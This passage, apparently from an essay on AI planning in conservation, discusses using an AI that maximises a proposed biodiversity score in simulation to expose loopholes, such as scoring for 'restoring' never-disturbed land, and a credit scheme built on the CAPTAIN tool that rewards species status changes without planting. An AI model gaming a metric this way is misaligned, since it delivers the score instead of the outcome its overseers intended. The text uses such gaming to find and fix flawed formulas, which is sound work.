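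The same ability to find loopholes could be useful before a metric takes effect. An agency could train an AI to maximise a proposed biodiversity score in simulation and then have ecologists inspect the strangest solutions. If the AI earned a high score by "restoring" land that had never been disturbed, the agency could fix the formula before paying anyone. This would automate the "pre-gaming" that Manheim recommends, though it would find only the loopholes that exist in the simulation.

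An AI planner has no profit motive, but the people who run it may. Silvestro and colleagues propose selling carbon and biodiversity credits together to finance restoration, and they use CAPTAIN to estimate how much the credits would have to be worth. In their example, a project earns one biodiversity credit for each species that moves out of the threatened categories, but the simulation can move a species out without any new plants. An operator paid per credit would have little reason to correct this.
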